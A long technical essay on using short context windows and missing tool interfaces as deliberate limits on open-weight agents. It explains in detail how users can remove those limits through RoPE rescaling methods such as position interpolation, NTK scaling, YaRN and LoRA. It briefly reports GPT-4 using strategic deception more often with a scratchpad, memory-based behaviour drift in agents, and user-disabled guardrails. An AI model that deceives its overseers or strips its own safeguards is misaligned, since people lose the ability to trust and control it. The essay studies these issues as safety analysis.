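# Short context windows and missing tool interfaces as limits on AI agents, and the cost of removing them

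## How context and interface limits hold back an agent

Context limits restrict how much text a language model can take into account at once, and interface limits restrict how its output can control other software. They matter most for agents, which are models that run in a loop, outputting an action, receiving the result and continuing until a task ends. A model with a short context window and no convenient way to call tools can still answer questions, translate a letter or write a small function. Tracking down a bug across forty source files is harder, because something has to keep a record of the files already read. A developer who wants to publish a capable model without publishing the core of an autonomous agent might therefore build in such limits deliberately. How much that achieves depends on where the limits are and what it costs other people to remove them.

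### Models, weights and windows

A large language model reads a sequence of tokens, units of text that average about three quarters of a word, and computes the probability of each possible next token. A program called a decoder picks one and appends it to the sequence, and the process repeats. The network's weights, a very large file of numbers, store what it learned in training. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. The most common serious modification is fine-tuning, or training the finished model further on a much smaller amount of data.

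A model is difficult to withdraw once its weights are published. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two OpenAI models. OpenAI reverted an April 2025 update of GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It cannot do the same for gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model with over 3 million monthly downloads. Any limit that a developer relies on in an open-weight model therefore has to work from the day of release, when other people are running it.

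The context window is the number of tokens a model can take into account at once. According to Real Python's glossary entry *context window*, these include the standing instructions, the conversation so far, tool descriptions and results, attached files, and the model's own output, including hidden reasoning. Osmani's *Context Window* gives sizes of about 4,000 tokens for early GPT models and 200,000 or more for current ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes language models as stateless, meaning that they retain nothing between calls. Each call can draw only on the model's weights and the text in the window, which is enough for a single question.

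### The agent loop

The program around the model, called the scaffold, turns it into an agent. Suppose the task is to repair a program that prints dates incorrectly. The scaffold builds a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, and the task itself. The model outputs a request for a list of files. The scaffold finds the request in the output, runs the command, and adds the request and the file list to the end of the prompt. It then sends the longer prompt back to the model, which outputs a request to open one of the files. The model's next requests might be for an edit, a test run, and another edit if the test fails. The loop stops when the model outputs a final answer or the scaffold reaches a preset limit.

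The request needs a form that a program can recognise. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the scaffold sends tool definitions in JSON (a text format for data that software reads easily) with each call to the model, and the model produces a tool call containing the tool's name and arguments. Many models also have tool-call tokens, reserved vocabulary items that show the scaffold where a tool call starts and ends.

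In *Slipstream*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026) call the accumulating text the agent's working state, which records observations, constraints, partial progress and open subgoals. If the early part of that text is lost, the agent can lose the reasons for its current step.

### A turn budget

A context window of W tokens holds (W − I) / T turns, rounded down, where I is the number of tokens in the standing instructions and T is the number each turn adds, counting both the action and its result. With 1,000 tokens of instructions and 1,000 tokens per turn, a 4,096-token window holds 3 turns and a 131,072-token window holds 130. In the date example, the smaller window has room for the agent to list the files, open one and edit it, but not to run the tests.

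These round numbers are illustrative, and they probably overstate how much the short window can hold. At 2,000 tokens of instructions and 1,500 per turn, the 4,096-token window holds a single turn, while the large one still holds 86. One long file or web page can overflow the short window.

Real tasks run well past 3 turns. In JetBrains' *When Tool-Calling Becomes an Addiction* (2025), a developer describes giving an agent a real software bug from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. The agent explored the code, wrote tests and attempted fixes for about 100 messages before reaching the limit of its context window. Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen fill the window even faster. According to Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference*, a million tokens holds at most half an hour of screenshots. At that rate, 131,072 tokens last about four minutes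 and 4,096 tokens about seven seconds.

If the scaffold has no plan for a full context window, either the session ends or the oldest content silently drops out, as *Beyond Compaction* describes. A long window also adds computation, because the scaffold resends the whole history at every turn. Over the 130 turns of the example, the model's input totals about 8.5 million tokens, though caching can avoid much of the repeated work. This reprocessing is one reason DeChant (2025), in *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied and mitigated*, doubts that longer windows will ever replace a separate memory.

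The budget counts only the turns in view, so an agent can run for longer if its scaffold replaces old turns with a summary (compaction). But accuracy tends to fall as the text grows, even when every relevant fact is still there, so 130 is an optimistic figure. Tasks also differ in how much they need to carry forward. The research organisation METR has measured a trend of agents completing ever longer tasks, and the forum post *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* raises the possibility that those tasks are in effect selected for not needing much memory. If so, a short window would hurt more on work whose later parts depend on earlier ones than on work an agent can do straight through.

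### A model that only answers

In this design, the developer builds in these weaknesses deliberately. They train a model to a high standard of knowledge and reasoning, then release it with a context window of, say, 4,096 tokens, no tool-call tokens, and no structured output (output guaranteed to follow a fixed format, such as a given JSON schema). The model still answers questions well, but when it runs in a loop, the early turns no longer fit in the window after the third turn, and the scaffold often cannot parse its requests.

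There is a decent argument that short context windows and missing tool interfaces hold back an agent. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026), an analysis of one agent system, uses a common breakdown of agents into planning, memory and tool use, which together turn a passive text generator into an active system. A short context window removes most of the memory, and missing interfaces make tool use awkward, so the system moves back towards a passive text generator. Context length also matters for the worst cases. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio and colleagues (2025) expect any AI plan to take control from humans to be complex and to stretch over a long time, which makes long-term planning an especially dangerous ability.

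A short window might also slow one kind of misuse that has little to do with agents. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model that lacked knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them when the prompt contained the answer, for instance in a textbook or a scientific paper. A 4,096-token window holds about 3,000 words, so a user could supply a passage but not a textbook.

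These limits also restrict honest users, who cannot give the model a long contract or build a harmless coding assistant on it. The limits can be useful even if they can be broken. Casper and colleagues argue that practical defences against tampering can at best make harmful fine-tuning "sufficiently onerous", which seems a fair standard here too.

### Where each limit sits

A limit can reside in software, in the range of positions the model saw during training, or in trained skill.

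The software part consists of a configuration file that sets the maximum context length, a chat template that arranges a conversation into the token format the model was trained on, and the decoder. All three are on the user's machine, so the user can change the length in a text editor, write a template with a section for tools, and install a decoder that blocks any token that would break a required format (constrained decoding). Reserved tool-call tokens are not needed, because a scaffold can detect tool calls by searching ordinary text for an agreed phrase.

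Raising a model's stated context length does not by itself let it use a longer context. A model trained on sequences of at most 4,096 tokens has had no training in relating two tokens 50,000 positions apart. Most current open models encode position by rotating pairs of numbers inside the attention calculation, a method called rotary position embedding (RoPE). RoPE can produce a rotation for any position, but past the training range it yields combinations that the weights were not trained to handle, and the output tends to degrade badly.

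An agent that has a tool-call format and enough context still needs trained skill to choose the right tool, read error messages correctly, try something else after a failure, and stop when the task is done. A decoder can force a model to output a valid tool call, but it cannot make the call sensible. Skill and the range of positions a model can handle both depend on the weights, but adding skill takes examples or practice runs of whole tasks, while extending the range takes training on longer text.

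| Restriction | Software | Positions seen in training | Trained skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short window | Maximum length in the configuration file | Nothing beyond the native window | Keeping to a plan over many turns |
| No tool-call tokens | Chat template, the scaffold's parser | – | Choosing tools, recovering from errors |
| No structured output | Decoder | – | Writing the format without enforcement |

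Only missing positions and missing skill require changing the weights, and some methods can partly make up for missing positions without doing so. The distinction matters because Casper and colleagues count a safeguard as distinctly relevant to open-weight models only if users cannot trivially disable it. Content filters shipped alongside a model do not meet that standard, and neither does a length setting or a missing template.

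Where a limit does lie in the model's weights, it is less clear which of two precedents applies. On Casper and colleagues' reading of independent tests, dozens of steps of adversarial fine-tuning have undone safety training that teaches a model to refuse and "unlearning" methods that try to erase knowledge, and several hundred steps have undone the best of them. Leaving material out of the training data from the start has held up better. Some models whose developers filtered out whole scientific domains resisted thousands of steps, though filtering for simpler traits such as toxicity did not give durable protection. An advocate of the design would say that a never-trained skill resembles a filtered domain, because there is no suppressed ability for fine-tuning to uncover. A sceptic would answer that general reasoning carries over to tool use in a way it does not to the details of virology.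 Casper and colleagues add that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, and they leave open whether the need to obtain training data is a real obstacle.

### The nearest proposals

Nobody appears to have proposed this exact combination, whether in writing on tool AI, non-agentic AI or the risks of open weights. Several people have proposed ideas similar to parts of it.

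Bengio and colleagues come closest, with a design they call Scientist AI. They break agency down into affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness and intelligence, and claim that removing any one of these would mitigate most categories of loss-of-control risk. They reason that a goal requires a persistent state, because the system has to keep track of what it is pursuing. Scientist AI therefore carries no goal from one query to the next. It takes a question and a candidate answer, and outputs the probability of that answer. The short-window release also has little state and few affordances, but it lacks Scientist AI's special training, and an ordinary chat model typically acquires some goal-directedness from being fine-tuned to follow instructions.

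Even so, Bengio and colleagues concede that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent. The user would repeatedly ask it what an agent would do to reach a goal, carry out the answers with external scaffolding, and feed new observations back in. This is again the agent loop, built around a model with no persistent state of its own. They propose a guardrail that uses Scientist AI itself to estimate the probability of harm and withholds the answer if that probability is above a threshold. With open weights, the guardrail would run on the user's machine, where the user could switch it off.

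Advocates of tool AI want much the same product but are sceptical about releasing it. *Engineering the future*, a chapter of Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep The Future Human*, opposes building superhuman general AI and favours smart, general but passive "oracles". It also concedes that once developers release powerful systems for general use and modification, "any built-in safety measures are likely removable", and calls for strong restrictions on what they may release. An earlier version of the essay, *Close the gates* (2023), proposes a limit on training. It argues that in the next few years developers should not train neural networks that outperform nearly everyone across a wide range of intellectual tasks.

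Drexler would put the limits on tasks. In his "open agencies", separate systems propose plans, criticise them and carry them out, all within time and budget constraints. He stresses that arbitrarily capable models could fill any of these roles. In a retrospective on his earlier work, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, he calls persistent memory "strictly optional". Whoever assembles the system can indeed leave it out, but with an open-weight release that choice belongs to anyone who downloads the model, including the people the developer worries about.

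Research on agent memory gives a reason to limit what an agent carries forward. DeChant cites an experiment in which researchers pressured GPT-4 to commit an illegal act in a simulation. The model used strategic deception about three times as often with a text scratchpad as without one. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), a harmless request to skip confirmation during a routine clean-up led agents to act without checking on later high-stakes tasks, although the tests covered mostly one model family and fairly short scenarios. The proposed remedies are controls on memory, not short context windows. DeChant wants memories that users can read, delete and detach and that agents cannot edit, and *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends separate controls over writing, retention, retrieval and deletion. These controls mostly belong to the system around the model, which a hostile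 user would be running.

Casper and colleagues list 16 open technical problems in managing the risks of open-weight models, from filtering training data to tracing modified models after release. The list doesn't include window length or the tool interface. The case for the design therefore rests on capability research. Those researchers measured how much a short window or a missing tool interface hurts because they wanted to remove the limit, so much of the best evidence that these limits work comes with a method for removing them.

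## Stretching the window by rescaling positions

In 2023 researchers at Meta, and several hobbyists posting on Reddit and GitHub, found a better way to extend a model past its native window, the length it was trained on. They changed the numbers that encode each token's position, so that a long text stays within the range of position signals the weights already handle, and then trained the model briefly. Training further on longer text without this change works badly. The change is small enough that anyone who downloads a model with a short window can make it, and most developers of large models now make a similar one themselves.

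### Attention and rotary positions

Attention is the step in which a model relates the tokens in its window to one another. For each token, an attention layer computes three vectors (lists of numbers): a query, a key and a value. To process the token at position m, the layer takes the dot product of its query with the key of every token so far, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. It turns these scores into weights and outputs the weighted sum of the values. In the compact form that *Higher-Dimensional Rotary Position Embedding* (2026) uses, the weight on token n is

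exp(q_m · k_n / √d) / Σ_i exp(q_m · k_i / √d)

where q_m is the query at position m, k_n is the key at position n, d is the number of entries in each, and the sum runs over all the tokens in view. This function, the softmax, makes the weights positive and makes them add up to 1. Tokens therefore compete, and a single very high score takes nearly all the weight away from the rest.

A dot product on its own carries no information about position. The same key would get the same score one token back or a thousand tokens back. RoPE, which Su, Lu and colleagues introduced in *RoFormer* (2021), adds the missing information by rotation. It groups the d entries of a query into d/2 pairs and treats each pair as an arrow in a plane. For a token at position m, it turns arrow number j through the angle m·θ_j, where

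θ_j = 10000^(−2j/d), for j = 0, 1, …, d/2 − 1

and it does the same to the keys. Arrow 0 turns by one radian (57 degrees) per token, so it completes a circle in about six tokens. With d = 128, the value in Meta's LLaMA 7B, arrow 63 needs about 54,000 tokens for one circle. The fast arrows separate neighbouring tokens, and the slow ones give a rough location in the text.

The dot product of two arrows depends only on their lengths and the angle between them. Rotation leaves the lengths alone. If the query stands at position m and the key at n, one arrow has turned by mθ_j and the other by nθ_j, so the angle between them has changed by (m − n)θ_j. Each pair therefore contributes

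|q_j| · |k_j| · cos(φ_j + (m − n)θ_j)

to the score, where φ_j is the angle between the two arrows before any rotation. The positions enter only through the difference m − n. All else being equal, a token at position 3,500 scores a token at 3,400 exactly as one at 500 scores one at 400.

### Why a model fails past its native window

Given that property, one would expect a model trained on 2,048 tokens to cope reasonably well with 4,000. It might not be able to use tokens more than 2,048 positions back, but it should handle nearer ones as before. Su and colleagues listed flexible sequence length as one of RoPE's advantages.

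In practice, the model's predictions collapse when the text is longer than its native window. In *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation*, Chen, Wong and colleagues (2023) measured this on LLaMA 7B, which has a native window of 2,048 tokens. They used perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely candidates a model is choosing between at each token, so lower is better. On a collection of books, LLaMA 7B's perplexity rose from 7.20 with 2,048 tokens of context to above 1,000 with 4,096, about as bad as an untrained model.

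Chen and colleagues also describe a question at position 3,000 whose answer is at position 2,900. The distance of 100 tokens is well within the training range, but the model still gets the question wrong. This happens because the token at position 3,000 also computes scores against roughly the first 950 tokens, at distances that never occurred in training, so training did not keep those scores small. To show how large these scores can get, the researchers fitted the sum of waves that RoPE produces to random points at distances up to 2,048. Within that range, the fitted curve stayed roughly between −1 and 1, but outside it the curve rose above 8,000. Almost every curve they fitted behaved similarly. In the softmax, a score that large takes all the attention, however close the answer is.

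The slow arrows are the likely cause. *MrRoPE* (2026) explains that an arrow that completes a full circle during training has passed through every angle, so longer text brings it no new ones. A slow arrow doesn't complete the circle. Over 2,048 tokens, arrow 63 in LLaMA 7B turns less than 14 degrees, and any longer text pushes it to angles that never occurred in training. *YaRN* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2023) notes that such an arrow also gives every position a unique angle relative to the first token. The network can then read off absolute positions, even though RoPE is supposed to encode only the distances between tokens.

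That may not be the complete explanation. *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* (2026) lists several newer explanations. One is a mismatch at unseen whole-number positions, which affects even arrows that covered their full range in training. Another is that in long text the groups of queries and keys spread out and overlap, and "attention sinks", early tokens that absorb surplus attention, absorb less of it.

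Chen and colleagues also tried fine-tuning on 8,192-token texts without rescaling the positions. Perplexity at 8,192 tokens fell from above 1,000 to 7.69, but the original model already had a perplexity of 7.20 with a quarter of the text. Fine-tuning stopped the extra context from ruining the predictions, but the model still didn't benefit from it.

Passkey retrieval was used to measure how far back the model could reach. The test hides a random five-digit number in a long run of filler sentences and asks for it at the end. The number was placed at 32 distances, with ten trials at each, and a distance counted as within reach if the model succeeded at least 20% of the time there and at every shorter distance. Even by this lenient standard, plain fine-tuning extended the reach from 2,048 tokens to only 2,560, after more than 10,000 training batches. If plain fine-tuning were the only method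 available, a short native window would be a serious obstacle.

### Position interpolation

Position interpolation avoids the unseen angles by shrinking positions to fit the native window. If L is the native window, L' the longer one and s = L'/L, it divides each position m by s before the rotation. (Equation 9 in the main text of *YaRN* multiplies by s instead, but the appendix has the correct form.) Extending the window from 4,096 to 131,072 tokens makes s equal to 32, so the last token moves from position 131,071 to 4,095.97 and neighbouring tokens are 1/32 of a position apart. Rotation works just as well for fractional positions as for whole ones. Later methods describe the rescaling as dividing every θ_j by s, which has the same effect.

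The model was not trained on fractional distances, but Chen and colleagues prove a limit on how far its attention scores can deviate there. If training has produced good scores at distances 7 and 8, for example, the score at 7.5 must lie close to the straight line between them, because the score is a sum of smooth waves and the fastest turns only one radian per token. If H is the largest product of query and key lengths in any pair, the deviation from that line is at most about dH/295. The matching bound for positions beyond the training range is at least 2dH, roughly 600 times larger.

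This comparison of worst cases does not predict quality. The interpolation bound does not contain s, so it is the same for doubling a window as for stretching it a thousandfold. In practice, the amount of stretch matters a great deal. Peng and colleagues report that earlier models extended this way began to degrade at around s = 8, even after fine-tuning.

The model still needs some training because the new spacing is unfamiliar. With interpolation and no training, LLaMA 7B had a perplexity of 16.1 at 8,192 tokens and 112 at 16,384. Chen and colleagues then trained it for 1,000 steps on ordinary next-token prediction. Most of the benefit came early, and after 200 steps both perplexities were already below the original model's 7.20. The final perplexities on the book collection were as follows:

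| Version of LLaMA 7B | 2,048 tokens | 4,096 | 8,192 | 16,384 | 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 7.20 | > 1,000 | > 1,000 | > 1,000 | > 1,000 |
| Plain fine-tuning to 8,192 | 7.21 | 7.34 | 7.69 | – | – |
| Interpolated to 8,192 | 7.13 | 6.96 | 6.95 | – | – |
| Interpolated to 16,384 | 7.11 | 6.93 | 6.82 | 6.83 | – |
| Interpolated to 32,768 | 7.23 | 7.04 | 6.91 | 6.80 | 6.77 |

In the last row perplexity keeps falling as the text gets longer, so the model makes some use of all 32,768 tokens. The gain is small, and on a set of mathematics papers the same model's perplexity fell from 2.82 at 2,048 tokens to 2.24 at 16,384 and then rose to 2.48 at 32,768. The 13-billion-parameter version followed the same pattern, which suggests that the method was near its limit at sixteen times the native window.

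On passkey retrieval, the interpolated models reached their full target length after 200 training steps, although the 32,768-token model dropped to 18,432 tokens in one later measurement before recovering. But the test is easy, because the passkey is the only unusual thing in the text. Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned the 16,384-token model to summarise long government reports. Its summaries shared about as many words with the human-written ones as a specialised summarisation model's did, but fewer two-word sequences.

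Stretching the window lowers accuracy on short text. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a short passage, LLaMA 7B's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.2% when its window was stretched to 8,192 tokens, and to 64.7% at 32,768. Chen and colleagues found smaller losses on most of their other tests, and suspect that BoolQ requires close attention to word order. That is consistent with the rescaling. At s = 16, the fastest arrow turns only 3.6 degrees between neighbouring tokens, down from 57.

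*How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (2026) describes rescaling as a trade in which each frequency covers a wider range of distances at a lower resolution. *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* cites a 2026 finding that interpolation can help a model connect tokens that move farther apart as the input grows, but can harm retrieval at a fixed distance and precise local alignment. An agent probably needs both abilities, since it has to connect an error message to an instruction far above it and copy a file path exactly.

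Just before Chen and colleagues released their work, they learned that a hobbyist writing as kaiokendev had published the same idea in a blog post and used it to extend a window from about 2,000 tokens to 8,000. People on Reddit and GitHub were already reporting that the method also worked with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. This is discouraging for developers who rely on a short window as a limit, because outsiders so easily found the main method for removing it.

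### Changing the base

Position interpolation slows every arrow by the same factor, although only the slow ones were causing trouble. A Reddit user called bloc97 proposed the next improvement, NTK-aware scaling. It is named after neural tangent kernel theory, which implies that networks have difficulty learning fine detail about a simple input, such as a position, if its encoding contains no high frequencies. Interpolation removes those frequencies. NTK-aware scaling slows the slowest arrow by the full factor s, leaves the fastest one unchanged, and slows the rest by factors in between.

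Changing a single number achieves this. Write the frequencies as θ_j = b^(−2j/d), where the base b is normally 10,000. The fastest arrow has j = 0, so its frequency is 1 whatever b is, and it needs no adjustment. The slowest has j = d/2 − 1, which makes its frequency b^(−(d−2)/d). The new base b' has to make that frequency s times smaller:

b'^(−(d−2)/d) = b^(−(d−2)/d) / s

Inverting both sides gives b'^((d−2)/d) = s · b^((d−2)/d), and raising both sides to the power d/(d−2) gives

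b' = b · s^(d/(d−2))

For d = 128 and s = 32, the new base is about 338,000. Arrow j turns s^(2j/(d−2)) times more slowly than before. That factor is 1 for the fastest arrow, about 5.8 for arrow 32 and 32 for the slowest.

The weakness is in the arrows between the two ends. In a model with a native window of 4,096 tokens, for example, arrow 46 takes about 4,700 tokens to turn a full circle, so in training it covered 87% of one. To stay within that range at 131,072 tokens, it would have to turn 32 times more slowly, but the new base slows it by a factor of only 12.6. It therefore turns through 2.2 circles, well outside the range covered in training.

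Peng and colleagues found that NTK-aware scaling does much better than interpolation without fine-tuning, but can do worse at the far end of the window after fine-tuning. They also found that the nominal scale factor s has to exceed the real extension by an amount that has to be found by trial. Meta's Code Llama, which used the method, had a nominal scale factor of 88.6 for a window of around 100,000 tokens, about 24 times its native length.

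Another Reddit user, emozilla, contributed dynamic scaling. With a fixed s, even a ten-word question has its positions stretched and suffers the loss on short text. Dynamic scaling sets s = max(1, l/L) at each step, where l is the current length of the text. Up to the native window, s is 1 and the model behaves as released. Past that point, the stretch increases gradually. This suits an agent, whose prompt starts short and grows with each turn. But to save work, inference programs usually store the keys of earlier tokens after rotating them, and these go out of date each time s changes, so with dynamic scaling the program has to store the keys unrotated.

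### YaRN

YaRN, from Peng and colleagues, treats the arrows according to how much of a circle each one covered in training. Its starting point is the wavelength, the number of tokens an arrow needs for a full circle:

λ_j = 2π / θ_j

Dividing the native window by the wavelength gives r = L/λ_j, the number of circles the arrow completed. If r is above an upper threshold β, the arrow has been round many times, and YaRN leaves it untouched. If r is below a lower threshold α, YaRN slows it by the full factor s, exactly as interpolation would. In between, a ramp function mixes the two:

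γ = (r − α) / (β − α)

new θ_j = (1 − γ) · θ_j / s + γ · θ_j

Peng and colleagues found by experiment that α = 1 and β = 32 work well for the Llama models. In a model with d = 128 and a native window of 4,096 tokens, these thresholds divide the 64 arrows as follows.

| Arrows | How many | Wavelength in tokens | Treatment at s = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20 | 21 | 6 to 112 | Untouched |
| 21–45 | 25 | 129 to about 4,080 | Partly slowed |
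| 46–63 | 18 | about 4,700 to 54,400 | Slowed 32 times |

Arrow 32, for example, has a wavelength of 628 tokens and completed 6.5 circles in training. Its γ is about 0.18, so it turns roughly five times more slowly. A third of the arrows keep their full sensitivity to word order, and those that never completed a circle stay within the range of angles they covered in training.

Peng and colleagues called this part "NTK-by-parts". YaRN adds an adjustment to the sharpness of attention, because more tokens compete for the same total weight in a long text. Suppose one relevant token scores 10 points above 4,095 irrelevant ones. The softmax gives it 84% of the weight. Among 131,071 irrelevant tokens, the same lead earns it only 14%. YaRN divides all scores by a temperature t below 1, which widens the gaps between them. For the Llama models the rule is

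√(1/t) = 0.1 · ln(s) + 1

At s = 32 the right-hand side is about 1.35. The software multiplies both the query and the key by 1.35, so every score grows by a factor of 1.81. In the toy case, the relevant token's lead becomes 18.1 points, which gives it over 99% of the weight and more than makes up for the dilution. Real attention is more complicated than the toy case, and the rule was not derived mathematically. Peng and colleagues fitted it to the settings that gave the lowest perplexity on LLaMA models of four sizes, then found that it also worked fairly well on Llama 2.

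Both adjustments go into the table of rotations, which the software computes in advance. YaRN therefore needs no change to the attention code, does not slow the model and works with standard libraries.

Peng and colleagues compared the methods on LLaMA 7B, with its context window stretched sixteen-fold from 2,048 tokens to 32,768. They measured perplexity on ten long mathematical documents, on which the unmodified model scores 4.05 at 2,048 tokens.

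| Method | 2,048 tokens, no training | 32,768 tokens, no training | 2,048 tokens, 400 steps | 32,768 tokens, 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position interpolation | > 100 | > 100 | 5.70 | 3.57 |
| NTK-aware | 5.23 | > 10 | 4.39 | 8.49 |
| NTK-by-parts | 6.04 | > 10 | 4.14 | 2.81 |
| YaRN | 4.61 | 3.45 | 4.19 | 2.77 |

After fine-tuning, YaRN barely beats NTK-by-parts and is slightly worse on short text. Without fine-tuning, it is the only one of the four methods that works at 32,768 tokens, so the temperature seems to matter most in that case. YaRN also trains faster than interpolation. When doubling Llama 2 7B's window from 4,096 tokens, it took 400 steps to match the result interpolation reached in 1,000.

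The main result from Peng and colleagues was a version of Llama 2 with a 128K window, up from the native 4,096 tokens. They first fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model for 400 steps with s = 16, using books cut into 64K pieces. Its perplexity on the mathematical documents was 2.42 at 65,536 tokens but above 10 at 131,072. The model failed at the longer length for the same reason the original had, because with s fixed at 16, any text over 65,536 tokens pushes the slow arrows out of their range. Raising s to 32 and training for another 200 steps brought perplexity at 131,072 tokens down to 2.37.

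The training text for those last 200 steps was still only 64K long. The model learned to handle 128K without training on any text of that length, which reduces the need to find very long documents. The whole process reportedly took 384 GPU-hours for the smaller model.

They also tested the extended models on passkey retrieval. The 128K versions found the passkey 99.4% of the time, averaged over every length tested, with ten attempts at each. The 13-billion-parameter Code Llama found it just as reliably at 128K, even though its perplexity was rising at that length. Peng and colleagues concluded that low perplexity does not guarantee that a model can attend to everything in its window. Passkey retrieval, in turn, does not test whether a model can use what it finds.

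Short-text ability slipped here too. These are Llama 2 7B's scores on four standard benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Original | YaRN to 64K | YaRN to 128K |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 43.8 | 42.5 | 41.7 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 53.1 | 52.3 | 52.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 77.8 | 78.8 | 78.4 |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common misconceptions) | 39.0 | 38.2 | 37.3 |

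The 13-billion-parameter model lost more on MMLU, falling from 55.8 to 51.9. Stretching the older LLaMA 7B sixteen-fold lowered its MMLU score from 35.7 to 30.0 with YaRN and to 32.7 with NTK-by-parts, so YaRN's temperature may even have hurt there. Peng and colleagues attribute some of the loss to training only on old books, and better training data might well reduce it. Still, their claim that YaRN can replace interpolation with "no downsides" needs some qualification if it also means no downsides against the original model. Someone who wanted an agent would probably accept losing about two points on an exam to gain 32 times the context.

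### What developers use now

These papers are from 2023, when 4,096 tokens was an ordinary window, and their models are weak by today's standards, but their methods are still in use. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares how the developers of 13 mainstream models extended their windows. All 13 models use RoPE, and the developers of 12 raised the base. NTK-aware scaling also raises the base, but developers usually choose the new value directly and call the method adjusted base frequency. Ten made no other change to the positions. DeepSeek-V3 uses YaRN to go from 4K to 32K and then to 128K. Qwen3's developers combined three methods. They raised the base from 10,000 to 1 million while training at 32K, then used YaRN and a training-free technique called DCA to reach 128K when the model runs.

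*RoVE* (2026) calls YaRN one of the most widely adopted techniques in production and gives DeepSeek-V4 as an example. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on those models, which have million-token windows, describes a heavily redesigned attention layer that still applies RoPE to the last 64 dimensions of each query and key. *Position Encoding in Transformers* (2026) describes a successor called LongRoPE, which searches for a separate scaling factor for each arrow and reportedly reached a window of about 2 million tokens.

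The newer recipes also handle models in which some layers attend only to recent tokens. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes extending the model's window from 8,192 tokens to 131,072 by applying YaRN only to the layers that attend to the entire text. The other layers attend no further back than they did in training, so they need no rescaling. Gemma 3 was the first to rescale only the full-attention layers, using position interpolation, and OLMo 3 followed. When the Mellum 2 team trained on long text but left the base unchanged in every layer, the model collapsed past 32K tokens, similar to what Chen and colleagues found with plain fine-tuning.

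Raising the base may have become the default because it works best when there is plenty of long training text. In *Cracks in the Foundation*, Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues (2026) compared it with a two-stage YaRN recipe on three models, and raising the base gave better results on all three. They attribute this to the YaRN recipe having less training at the full 64K length. YaRN needs little training, which matters more to an outsider with a few GPUs than to a large developer.

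According to the survey, GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek-V3 both had 4K windows for the main part of their training, and Llama 3 had 8K. Tu and colleagues count over 14 trillion tokens of DeepSeek-V3's training at 4K, followed by half a trillion for the extension. Models normally have short windows until the last stages of training. A developer who released a model restricted to 4,096 tokens would therefore be publishing a familiar intermediate product, and the instructions for extending its window are public.

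### Models that resist stretching

Changing the version of RoPE does not look like a promising way for a developer to make a model's window harder to stretch. *LeRoPE* (2026) tests a variant in which the model learns its own frequencies during training. With unmodified positions, this variant degrades past the native window more sharply than ordinary RoPE does, as such a developer would want. But YaRN works on it without modification, and the combination gave the best long-text results in the comparison.

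The design of the attention layers looks more promising. Bertsch and colleagues trained 26 models of about 7 billion parameters on identical data and then extended each one to 64K by the same recipe. The models differed in four design choices, all of which real model families have made:

- normalising queries and keys before the dot product
- sharing keys and values between groups of queries
- restricting most layers to the latest 4,096 tokens
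- training at 4,096 tokens rather than 8,192

On HELMET, a suite of long-text tasks, scores at 32K ranged from 29.9 to 56.4. Normalisation lowered scores more than any other single choice, by around 4 to 6 points, while the 4,096-token training window lowered them by only a point or two. Combining three or more of the choices reduced the score by up to 47%.

Additional training did not close the gap. The worst design scored lower after 50 billion tokens of extension training than the Llama 3 design did after 1 billion. The differences hardly showed on short text, since average scores on 16 ordinary benchmarks before the extension explained only 17% of the variation in long-text scores afterwards. A developer could therefore, in principle, choose a design that answers short questions normally but extends poorly to long text, which would be a more durable limit than a short training window.

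Bertsch and colleagues meant all this as a warning to developers who want long windows, and nobody seems to have tried using it as a safeguard. Their models were small and had much less training than a released model would. Even the worst design kept about half the score of the best one after a standard extension. Nobody has searched for a recipe suited to such designs, since most published recipes were developed on Llama models.

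## Making the extra training cheap, or skipping it

Rescaling the positions takes no extra compute. Most of the methods so far then train the model for a few hundred steps on longer text, and this accounts for nearly all the compute used to extend a window. *LongLoRA* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2023) points out that the position-interpolation researchers used 32 A100s, Nvidia's main data-centre GPU of the time, to extend LLaMA's window from 2,048 tokens to 8,192, and 128 of them for longer windows. Few people outside large laboratories could do that. Within months other researchers were doing comparable work on a single machine, and some have since dropped the training altogether.

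### Why long text is expensive to train on

Attention compares every token with every earlier one, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. A text of 8,192 tokens is four times as long as one of 2,048, so it takes 16 times the attention computation.

Total computation grows more slowly than attention's, because the rest of the network processes tokens one at a time and its computation grows only in proportion to the length. Chen, Qian and colleagues calculate that attention accounts for 24.5% of the computation in Llama 2 7B at 8,192 tokens and 72.2% at 65,536. A text of 65,536 tokens takes about 22 times as much computation to process as one of 8,192, but it also contains eight times as many tokens to learn from. The computation per token is therefore about 2.7 times higher, which is substantial but not prohibitive.

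Memory is often the harder limit, because training must store intermediate results for the whole text until the weight updates are computed. Full fine-tuning of Llama 2 7B took 46 GB on each GPU at 8,192 tokens and 69 GB at 32,768, and at 65,536 it did not fit on an A100. Those runs already used FlashAttention-2, a program that avoids storing the full table of attention scores. Without it, even a LoRA run failed at 16,384 tokens.

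### LongLoRA

The small matrices that LoRA adds come in pairs. For each large weight matrix W it trains two thin ones, B and A, and adds their product:

W' = W + BA

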